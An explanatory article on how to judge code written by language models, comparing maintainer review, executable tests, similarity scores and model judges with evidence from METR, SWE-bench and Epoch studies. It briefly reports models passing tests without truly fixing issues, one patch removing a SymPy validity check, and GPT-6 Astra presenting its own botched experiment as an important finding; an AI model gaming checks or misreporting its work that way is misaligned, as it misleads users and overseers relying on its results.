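# Expert review and automatic scoring of code written by language models

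## What can be judged in a piece of code, and who or what can judge it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also write software. Some finish a line while a programmer types, and others take a written request, edit several files of an existing project and return a complete change. Anyone who builds, buys or compares these models needs to know how good their code is, and can find out in broadly two ways. In expert review, experienced developers read the code and give a verdict. In automatic scoring, a computer scores the code without anyone looking at the individual output, which costs so little that a laboratory can repeat it thousands of times. The two methods can disagree about the same piece of code, and then somebody has to decide which one counts as correct.

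### One small change

Suppose an online shop's code contains this Python function, which works out the average rating of a product:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

A new product has no ratings, so the function divides by zero and crashes. A user reports the crash, and a language model proposes two extra lines:

```python
def average(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
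    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The change works in the narrow sense that it stops the crash. But the bug report didn't include the correct result, and it may not be 0. A shopper would take a rating of 0 for a terrible one, and the shop might prefer `None`, Python's value for "nothing here".

The change may also cause problems elsewhere in the code. For example, the product page might already catch the crash and print "no ratings yet". After the change, the code would no longer crash, so every new product would appear with zero stars.

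Tests, documentation, style and scope can be judged too. A careful programmer would add a test, a small program that runs the function and compares the result with the expected one, so that nobody brings the crash back by accident. If the documentation still warns that an empty list causes an error, it is now wrong. The name `xs` is a problem of style, since other readers will have to guess what it stands for. If the model also reformatted forty unrelated lines, that is a problem of scope, because a reader will struggle to find the two that matter.

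We can settle some of these points by running the code and others by reading it. The choice between 0 and `None` depends on what the shop wants.

### How a project accepts a change

Most projects have a routine for catching such problems. A contributor copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the edits into the shared version, with the added and removed lines marked. Other developers then review it. GitHub is a website that hosts a great deal of open-source code, and its *Pull request reviews* lists three options for a reviewer: leave a general comment, approve the change as ready to merge, or request changes that the author should make first. A maintainer, a developer with the authority to accept changes into the project, makes the final decision. A pull request is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it without substantial further work. If the project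 has already accepted a human's solution to the same problem, researchers call that solution the golden patch.

scikit-learn's *Contributing*, the guide for people who want to change a popular Python library for machine learning, has checklists that cover most of the shop example. Contributors must leave unrelated lines alone and document their code. A bug fix needs a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Reviewers look at naming, readability, speed and backwards compatibility (whether programs that rely on the old version still run). But the first item on the reviewers' list is whether the project wants the change at all, and whether its benefits justify the cost of maintaining it. Two core developers have to approve before anything goes in.

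Google requires three approvals for a change to its own code. One engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and someone certified in the programming language checks the style. One person often fills all three roles. Google values comprehension more than correctness, because people read code many more times than they write it. It encourages reviewers to approve a change that improves the codebase even if it isn't perfect, and to propose an alternative only if the alternative is easier to understand or works better.

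Whether a change is mergeable depends on the project as well as the code. This matters for expert review in research, where the reviewer may be an experienced programmer who has never worked on the project, and may read the code without running it.

### Scoring by tests

Test-based scoring counts an output as correct if it passes a fixed set of executable tests. For the shop function, one test might check that `average([4, 5])` gives 4.5 and another that `average([])` gives 0. The pass rate is the share of outputs that pass all of their tests. (Some benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, also report the share of individual tests passed, which gives credit for half-working code.)

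*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short, handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Later benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified also use tests to judge code, but for repairs in real projects.

A model usually writes different code each time it gets the same problem, so one attempt per problem gives a shaky number. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate $n \geq k$ attempts at each problem (200 in their case), count the $c$ attempts that pass, and compute

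$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

which they then average over all problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$ without putting any back, are all failures.

If a model makes $n = 10$ attempts at a problem and $c = 3$ of them pass, then pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.83 for pass@5, but Chen and colleagues show that it underestimates pass@k on average.

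A pass@5 of 0.92 means that at least one of five attempts works 92% of the time, but a user who asks once gets working code 30% of the time. To get the higher rate, the user would need a way to pick the working attempt out of the five, which the benchmark does by running its tests.

### Scoring by resemblance

Writing good tests takes work, and so does setting up a machine to run them. A similarity measure needs only a reference solution, such as the golden patch, and scores how closely the output resembles it as text. The simplest is edit similarity. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, define it as

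$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer snippet}},$$

where the Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one snippet into the other.

If the reference is the line `if not xs:` from the shop function, a model might write `if len(xs) == 0:` instead, which does exactly the same thing for a Python list. Turning one into the other takes 10 edits, and the longer line has 16 characters, so the score is $1 - 10/16 = 0.375$. Another model might write `if xs:`, which is the opposite condition and makes the function return 0 for every product that has ratings. That takes only 4 edits, and the longer line has 10 characters, so the wrong line scores 0.6, well above the correct one.

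BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's runs of one to four tokens (words, names and symbols) also occur in the reference, with a penalty for output that is too short:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1-r/m}\right)\cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log p_i\right).$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the output's runs of $i$ tokens that match, while $r$ and $m$ are the lengths of the reference and the output. ChrF works with runs of one to six characters, and combines precision $P$ (the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference) with recall $R$ (the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output):

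$$\text{ChrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{R+\beta^2 P}.$$

The usual choice is $\beta = 2$, which gives recall more weight, though some researchers weight the two equally.

The two equivalent lines above share no run of four tokens, so $p_4$ is zero and standard BLEU is zero too. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022) point out that if the reference has seven tokens and the output gets all but the fourth right, the score is still zero. Smoothed versions of BLEU avoid this. BLEU can also score useless code well above zero. In an example from the same paper, the task was to join the strings a, b and c, and a model produced code that builds a set out of a, b and b, which scores 48 out of 100.

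An average score over many outputs can also hide how often a model writes useful code. Evtikhiev and Sokolov compare two models that both average 50. One scores 50 on every output and may never produce anything useful, while the other writes perfect code half the time, scoring 100 on those outputs and 0 on the rest.

Similarity measures are limited mainly because any task has a huge number of correct solutions and the reference is only one of them. But when two outputs fail every test, so that tests can't separate them, resemblance to a correct solution can help identify a near miss that a developer might fix in seconds.

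### Scoring by another model

A model judge is a language model used to grade or compare code. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which the judge receives the code, the criteria, the type of evaluation and sometimes a reference solution, and returns a verdict, optionally with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The criteria may be a single word, such as "correctness", or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with weights. A rubric for the shop example might give five points for removing the crash, three for keeping the product page working, and one each for correct documentation and for leaving unrelated lines alone.

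*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes point-wise from pair-wise judging. In point-wise judging, the model sees one output and scores it, typically from one to five. In pair-wise judging, it sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. The paper runs each pair twice with the order swapped, so that a tendency to pick whichever comes first cancels out.

Comparing changes is enough to rank models, but it can't establish whether to merge a change, because one of the two wins even if both break the product page. Grading each change addresses that question, but only after somebody has decided what a four out of five means and what score a change needs to be merged.

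### Checking one judgement against another

To find out how often an automatic score is wrong, we need something to compare it with. Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of such tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and a gold standard as a reference standard that is free of error. People who evaluate code tend to use the two terms interchangeably, which is unfortunate because nobody has an error-free way of judging code.

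Suppose a model produces 200 outputs. Reviewers judge each one, and a set of tests scores them automatically. The test results are then compared with the reviewers' verdicts, which serve as the reference standard.

| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 70 | 40 (false positives) | 110 |
| Tests fail | 10 (false negatives) | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

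A false positive is an output that the automatic score accepts and the reference standard rejects, such as a change that removes the crash but breaks the product page. A false negative is the reverse, such as an output that returns `None`, which the shop would have accepted, when the test requires 0.

The tests pass 55% of the outputs, while reviewers accept only 40%. The tests pass 70 of the 80 acceptable outputs, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and fail 80 of the 120 unacceptable ones, a specificity of about 67%. If someone merged every output that passed, 40 of the 110 merged (36%) would be unacceptable.

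Totals can also hide errors. If the tests produced 30 false positives and 30 false negatives, they would accept 80 outputs, the same number as the reviewers, but would still be wrong about 60 outputs overall.

All of this depends on which verdict is used as the reference standard. If the tests were the standard, the same 40 outputs would count as good code that overly strict reviewers had rejected.

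### Reliability and validity

A reference standard can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same output agree. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, distinguishes several types, including stability over time, consistency across different forms of the same evaluation, and agreement between raters. Validity is how far a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity.

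A perfectly repeatable score can be invalid. The shop's two tests will pass the `return 0` version every time they run, even though it always returns zero stars. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, notes that a benchmark can likewise reproduce a score exactly while leaving out part of what it should cover.

By contrast, reviewers can disagree fairly often and still be accurate as a group. Suppose each reviewer reaches the right verdict on a change 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three reviewers is then right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. Adding reviewers therefore improves accuracy, whereas rerunning the same two tests would not.

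A panel of reviewers can be sound as a whole even though a single noisy verdict is weak evidence. But a bigger panel won't help if every reviewer dislikes the same unfamiliar coding style, because they'll share their mistakes. Noise also doesn't cancel by itself when each change gets only one reviewer. If 40 out of 100 changes are mergeable, reviewers who are right 80% of the time will accept 32 of those and 12 of the other 60, for an acceptance rate of 44% instead of 40%. That's roughly why *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, counts consistency between raters as a necessary condition for a valid score.

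*Measurement Without Validity* lists several kinds of evidence that a score is valid, and they apply easily to code. The score should cover everything that matters (tests alone leave out documentation). It should correlate with some outside fact, such as whether the maintainers merged the change. It should also agree with other measures of the same thing, and it shouldn't track irrelevant features like the length of the code. In practice, researchers often check a model judge by its agreement with people. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this proves little if the human judgements are invalid, for instance because the raters never got a clear definition of what they were rating.

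### Three candidates for the reference standard

Expert review is the traditional way to judge code. According to He and colleagues, evaluation by experienced developers is the ideal, but it is slow and expensive, and reviewers get tired. Expert review is appealing because a reviewer can in principle notice anything, including the product page that nobody thought to test.

Chen and colleagues argue for judging code by executable tests because programmers already judge it that way, and a project usually won't accept new code until it passes them. Tests also check what the code does when it runs, which a reader has to work out in their head.

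The third candidate is a model judge that applies a rubric written by experts. The experts write down once, for each task or for a whole project, what a good solution must do, and the model can then judge any number of outputs without taking more of their time. For this to serve as a reference standard, the experts have to get the criteria right in advance, and the model has to apply them as the experts would have.

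## The case for expert review as the standard

Programmers write code for a project to accept and for other people to read and change later. Supporters of expert review therefore treat the decision to merge as the outcome that matters, and consider tests or a model judge useful only insofar as they predict that decision. In their view, if a change passes the tests but the maintainers would reject it, the test result is wrong.

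Two studies by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, supply most of the evidence. The earlier one, *Research Update* (August 2025), also gives the reasoning, which is that many things a project wants are hard to express as a test. For example, it is hard to write a program that decides whether documentation explains a function well, but a developer can judge this by reading it.

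METR also suspects that test scores overstate the abilities of language models in particular. AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. A program often assigns the reward, for example by running tests. Models might therefore improve faster at passing tests than at the parts of the job that no program checks.

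In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. Yet the best models of the time could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs in real projects that is scored by tests. These results are a little easier to reconcile if "resolve" means "pass the tests", and a developer still has to clean up the code.

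One problem with this position is that a maintainer who merges a change is only forecasting that it will be worth having, and it may still cause trouble a year later. The decision also depends on the maintainer's taste and the project's priorities that month. METR describes maintainer review as a "market test" for code, and expects that the standards may shift as AI systems write and review more of it. A defender can reply that the forecast, unlike a test result, comes from someone who will have to live with the consequences. I think that is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how good the forecasts are.

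### Code that passes its tests and still needs work

For the 2025 study, METR took 18 issues from two of the projects in its developer trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library of about 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool of about 100,000 lines. Human maintainers had already resolved all of them, taking from 20 minutes to four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR picked only issues for which the human author had written tests, beginning with the shortest issues.

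An agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself, then tried to resolve each issue. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with fairly basic tools and had no access to the tests. METR discarded several runs in which the agent found the human's solution on GitHub.

One of the stdlib-js tasks asks for a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. The human author wrote 26 checks for it. Apart from confirming that the function exists and takes three arguments, they all compare its result with the expected one for inputs such as ordinary words, emoji and negative positions. None of them would detect missing documentation. The agent's version starts by rejecting arguments of the wrong type, which the human's version doesn't do. No check supplies such an argument, so the checks can't distinguish the two versions. Somebody who knows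 the project has to judge whether the extra lines are a sensible precaution or clutter.

Across all the issues, the agent passed every one of the human author's tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 percentage points either way. METR's staff then drew one run per task at random and read 15 of the resulting pull requests. They asked whether each one was mergeable, and the answer was no all 15 times. They sorted the problems into five categories, and one pull request could have several:

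| Problem | Runs that failed the tests (11) | Runs that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Major parts of the change lack adequate tests | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Errors in formatting, style checks or type declarations | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

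Apart from core functionality, the problems were about as common in the runs that passed the tests as in those that failed. We'd expect this if test results are only weakly related to the quality of documentation or style. But the right-hand column describes only four pull requests. Even if a third of all test-passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 20% of the time.

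The result also depends on how strict the reviewers were. A pull request had to be free of all five problems to count as mergeable, and 14 of the 15 lacked adequate tests. A project that doesn't ask contributors for tests would still have found none of them mergeable, because each had at least three of the five problems. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict rules about documentation and formatting, and METR expects that agents may do better where the rules are looser. Better tools or project-specific instructions might also have helped.

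A bigger weakness is that METR's staff did the grading. They don't maintain stdlib-js or hypothesis, and they knew that an agent had written the code. They also estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request mergeable, by comparing it with the human's solution. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 pull requests and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, each of which needed at least 15 minutes. METR calls these estimates very rough.

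The repair estimates are rough, but they complicate the verdict of zero out of 15, because "not mergeable" covers both a change that is nearly finished and one that is useless. The averages imply about 48 minutes of repairs for the runs that failed the tests, roughly twice the 26 minutes for those that passed. Those 26 minutes are a third of the time that the original author took on average, so a developer who starts from such a change might save time, depending on how long it takes to read the code and find the problems.

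### Asking the people who decide

For its March 2026 study, METR recruited four active maintainers with the authority to merge code, contacting them by cold email. Two were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one was from pytest (which runs tests). METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

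The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5). METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each change to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they would in real life, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They accepted each pull request or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the code was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

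The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, which the same projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of them, but would have accepted all 47 if they were perfectly consistent and standards never changed.

METR therefore reports every score as a percentage of what the golden patches achieved. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the normalised score is 34/68, or 50%. The golden patches all pass the tests, so normalising doesn't change the test scores. On average, the normalised maintainer score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.7 points. Before normalising, the gap was 34.9 points.

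It helps to see roughly where these figures come from. Five models and 95 issues make 475 attempts, of which 265 passed the tests. The raw gap then implies the following approximate rates:

| | Pass the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Golden patches (47 reviewed) | 100% | 68% |
| All attempts by the models (475) | 56% | 21% |
| The models' attempts that passed the tests (265) | 100% | 37% |

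Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives about 31%, which is about 25 points below the test score and close to METR's own figure. METR bases its headline claim on the bottom row, where 37 is a little over half of 68. It claims that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

Of the 475 attempts, 210 failed the tests, and METR counted these as rejections without having maintainers review them all. That would be unfair if the tests often fail good code. To check, METR had maintainers look at 31 failing changes across 27 issues, and they found that the tests had rejected valid code on just one issue. If that rate (3.7%) held for all 210 failing attempts, about eight more changes would count as mergeable, which would narrow the raw gap by less than two points.

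The choice between 24.2 and 34.9 matters more, and it depends on why maintainers rejected a third of the golden patches. If those patches were all fine and the rejections were mistakes, maintainers would presumably make the same mistake with good code from a model, and dividing by 0.68 corrects for it. (If maintainers also accept some bad code by mistake, the division inflates that too, and the normalised score is too high.) But if the rejected patches fall short of what the projects now want, there is no mistake to correct, and the raw figure is better.

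An error in the other direction is also possible. The golden patches are public, and METR warns that maintainers may have recognised some of them. If maintainers approved those too readily, the true baseline is below 68%. With a baseline of 50%, for example, the models' 21% would become 42%, and the gap would shrink to about 14 points. The baseline is also based on only 47 patches, and METR's standard error doesn't include that uncertainty.

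Minor objections to nearly finished work can't account for most of the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' judgments. The maintainers may have rejected some work for small faults, since they rejected a third of the golden patches but rated them 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR therefore also tried a more lenient criterion, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer put it more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of golden patches met this criterion, but the models' normalised scores were still only about half their test scores.

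The study differed from an ordinary review in several ways. Projects normally use continuous integration, a system that runs the tests and style checks on every pull request, but METR couldn't keep it working on such old versions of the code. Instead it told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests, which could have made them more willing to trust that the code worked. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any. This favoured the models, since that complaint applied to nearly every pull request in the 2025 study.

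However, each model had one attempt, with no chance to respond to a reviewer. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the golden patches are the result of that process. A model that received the maintainers' comments might fix many of the problems in minutes. For this reason, METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, or that the 37% and 68% above are a fair comparison of AI and people. It argues that a test score of 60% doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues by itself.

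The study covers one way of running the models on part of one benchmark. The gap appears in all three projects, though METR found only weak evidence about how it changes over time. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from the second half of 2025, so the size of the gap could be quite different for models of late 2026.

The move from "none" to "about half" can't be read as progress, because the two studies don't measure the same thing. The human solutions in the 2025 study changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, and a larger change gives a reviewer far more to object to.

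### What reviewers object to

The maintainers in the 2026 study gave one main reason for each rejection. Some objected to the quality of the code, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others said the change broke something else in the project or didn't resolve the issue.

Failure of core functionality is the most awkward of these complaints for test-based scoring, because tests are supposed to establish whether the code works. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that maintainers also reported core functionality failures more often in its passing code. The maintainers had no test runs of their own to consult, however, so they may have misread the code in some cases.

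Reviewers rejected later models' code for different reasons. They accepted about as many changes from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone, where the older model would have failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. A test score would have shown the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, but little of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

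Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, looked at a whole program written from scratch. They gave three models the same 14 prompts for a university assignment to build an evolutionary tree from the DNA of several species, and asked for code ready for real use. Each model tried three times. The researchers checked the output with seven tests and graded the code's quality with SonarQube, a program that searches code for known bad patterns. Then ten developers recruited through LinkedIn read one program by each model and filled in a questionnaire.

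SonarQube gave all nine programs the top grade for security, reliability and maintainability. The developers were less impressed, especially with GPT-4.1's program, which they said had a chaotic structure, unhelpful comments and missing documentation. They also pointed out that it had settings written directly into the code, so changing them meant editing the program. The researchers had asked for settings that were easy to adjust, but neither their tests nor SonarQube detected the problem. The researchers hadn't thought to cover it in the questionnaire either, and learned of it only because they had left a box for free comments.

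### When two models have similar scores

Test scores appear to be too high by different amounts for different models, though the evidence for this is thinner. In the 2026 study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models. If the scores were too high by the same amount for both models, someone who only wanted to pick the better one might not mind, and expert review would cost a lot without changing the choice.

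Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

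In an earlier round, in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% each. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this score is the share of rubric items the work met, not the share of work accepted, and that only a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. If an employee had submitted work that scored 65%, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for changes.

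Most of the tasks weren't programming, either. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five areas for the October round's 11 tasks: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Only the interactive data tools are software, though some of the other work requires code. The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. The 65% is an average over all the areas, so it probably understates how well they did on code.

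The tie at 65% may also hide a difference in programming that automatic benchmarks can detect. Lee split up the index for the same two models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks. Epoch's results therefore show that a model can top the benchmarks and still fall short of a professional standard, but they don't show that expert review would rank the models differently on code. To find out, Epoch would need to score the same programming tasks by both expert review and automatic scoring, as METR did.

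One example from the October round shows what a knowledgeable reader can add. Hong and colleagues describe how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Code with this flaw can run without an error, and a test would catch the flaw only if whoever wrote it had anticipated the problem.

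The developers' ranking of the models in the study by Szych and Schwerk differed from the test results. DeepSeek-V3's program passed five of the seven tests, GPT-4.1's passed four and Claude Opus 4's passed two. Asked which program they would rather work on, six developers chose Claude's and four chose DeepSeek's. But if each of them had tossed a coin between those two, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in four. The researchers also meant to show the developers each model's most correct program, but they mistakenly used Claude's first attempt, even though its third had passed three tests.

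This result doesn't clearly favour expert review. The developers may have sensibly preferred a tidy program with bugs to a messier one that worked better, since bugs in tidy code are easier to fix. Or they may have read the code without noticing how much of it was wrong.

### How much one verdict is worth

The best evidence that tests leave out something maintainers care about is the 2026 study's comparison of golden patches with the models' changes. Both groups had passed the same tests, but the maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches and about 37% of the models' changes. If the maintainers had simply been erratic, the two rates would have been about the same. The people who wrote the golden patches had the benefit of feedback, but that doesn't weaken the evidence, because feedback is one way to improve code beyond what the tests check. The main alternative explanation is that the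 maintainers recognised the golden patches, or guessed from the style which changes came from a model, and judged them accordingly, but this would have to account for a difference of about 30 points.

A maintainer can still be wrong about a particular change. The maintainers rejected about 15 of the 47 golden patches, even though their own projects had merged all of them. Either someone misjudged those patches, at the time or in the later review, or the standards changed in between, and METR's data can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers can estimate such inconsistency and allow for it across hundreds of changes, as METR tried to do, but not for a single change. If each maintainer's verdict were the reference standard, those 15 or so patches would count as false positives for the tests, although the projects had merged them.

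## The case for executable tests as the standard

A reference standard should give the same result each time it is applied to the same code. Tests normally do this no matter who runs them, whereas METR's maintainers sometimes contradicted their own projects' earlier decisions. Supporters of tests can admit that a maintainer notices more and still prefer a standard that other people can check. Anyone can confirm that `average([4, 5])` returns 4.5, but two developers may never agree on whether a program is "chaotic".

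A test result also depends only on what the code does. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study of 177 correct bug fixes, of which 45 were written differently from the developer's own solution, and some changed a different part of the program. A similarity measure would give those fixes lower scores, and a reviewer who expected the usual solution might distrust them, but they would all pass a good test.

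Tests also take little effort to repeat. The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) focuses on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts each, or 8,832 attempts in total. Paid reviewers in a study described below took about 50 minutes per review. At that rate, one person would need 7,360 hours to review every attempt, which is more than three years of full-time work.

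Test-based scores are also easy to correct, because someone who finds a fault in a test can fix it and rescore every old output. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) rescored 11,041 code changes after adding stricter tests. If human reviewers change their view of what counts as adequate documentation, someone has to read everything again.

Tests aren't perfectly repeatable. Results can depend on the operating system or the version of Python, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that Epoch has validated on its own computers. Some tests are flaky, meaning they pass on one run and fail on the next. Researchers can find most of these by running them many times, but repetition won't expose a test that gives the wrong answer every time. Wu and colleagues describe an early evaluation of automatic repairs to PHP, a programming language, in which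 the repaired program helped run the tests that judged it.

### Defects that readers overlook

Reviewers miss bugs even when they have plenty of time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT, and had other contractors review it. The reviewers reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers.

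McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments than the models. Some contractors also didn't know the Python libraries used in the code, and some of the bugs were hard to find. However, the models raised more false alarms and trivial complaints. The contractors were also reading short snippets from strangers, and a scikit-learn maintainer reviewing scikit-learn code might do much better.

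*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off? (2026)* provides newer evidence from bugs in pull requests. Human reviewers had identified half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were discovered only afterwards. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second in its top five comments. Most of the bugs that human reviewers missed could therefore have been caught in review. But the benchmark was designed with an even split, so the split doesn't show how often human reviewers miss a bug.

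Neither study compares reviewers with tests. The bugs found after a merge had presumably passed the project's own tests as well as review. But a test with the right input can reveal a fault that is hard to see by reading the code.

A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that creating an ordinary point in a certain mode raised an error about imaginary coordinates. A model removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, and its change passed the benchmark's tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, had to look up two other functions in the library before they could see what was wrong. A short test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate in that mode reveals the problem immediately, because SymPy should reject the point but, with the model's change, accepts it.

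### Whether tests rank models correctly

Test scores that are too high can still rank models correctly, which is all that many people need. Even METR doesn't object to using benchmarks to compare models.

*Beyond Pass@k*, an ICML 2026 study, seems to support using executable tests as the standard. It introduces PairEval, a set of 1,800 coding tasks with reviews by 120 developers, and a composite score for readability, style and ease of review. Across six model families, the composite score correlated with pass@1 at $r = 0.92$.

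The study sounds large, but this correlation rests on six points, one for each model family. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right),$$

which for $r = 0.92$ and $n = 6$ runs from 0.43 to 0.99. The true relationship could be anything from fairly loose to almost perfect.

A single weak model can also produce a high correlation. Take these invented scores:

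| Model | pass@1 (%) | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 68 |
| C | 62 | 64 |
| D | 64 | 70 |
| E | 66 | 62 |
| F | 68 | 66 |

The correlation across all six models is 0.96. Without model A it is −0.30, so pass@1 doesn't help in choosing among the five models that anyone would consider using. PairEval's six families may not follow this pattern, but $r$ alone can't rule it out.

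Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest composite score of the base models, but not the highest pass@1. When the researchers trained a model further to improve its composite score, that score rose by 16 points while pass@1 fell by only 0.01. If some companies start training for readability and others don't, the correlation between composite score and pass@1 among today's models may not last. The composite score also doesn't measure whether a project should merge the code.

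Yu and colleagues provide a larger comparison, though it compares tests with stricter tests. They used GPT-5 to write extra tests and rescored the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All 30 changed rank, and the leader fell to fifth. The top five had started within 2.4 percentage points of one another, so small changes in score could reorder them. An earlier set of extra tests, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 code changes that had passed the original tests, but still altered 24 of the 30 ranks.

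Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 if the order stays the same, is more informative than the number of agents that moved. It was 0.98 with UTBoost and 0.82 with the stricter tests. The original tests therefore seem adequate for separating strong agents from weak ones but poor for choosing among the leaders.

### How people built SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified relies heavily on human judgement. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks based on resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and must not break any of the selected tests that passed both before and after it.

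However, developers wrote the new tests to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a scikit-learn issue reporting that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires a warning that the setting will disappear in a later version, worded exactly as the project agreed in the pull request discussion. The model can't see that discussion, so it would have to guess the wording.

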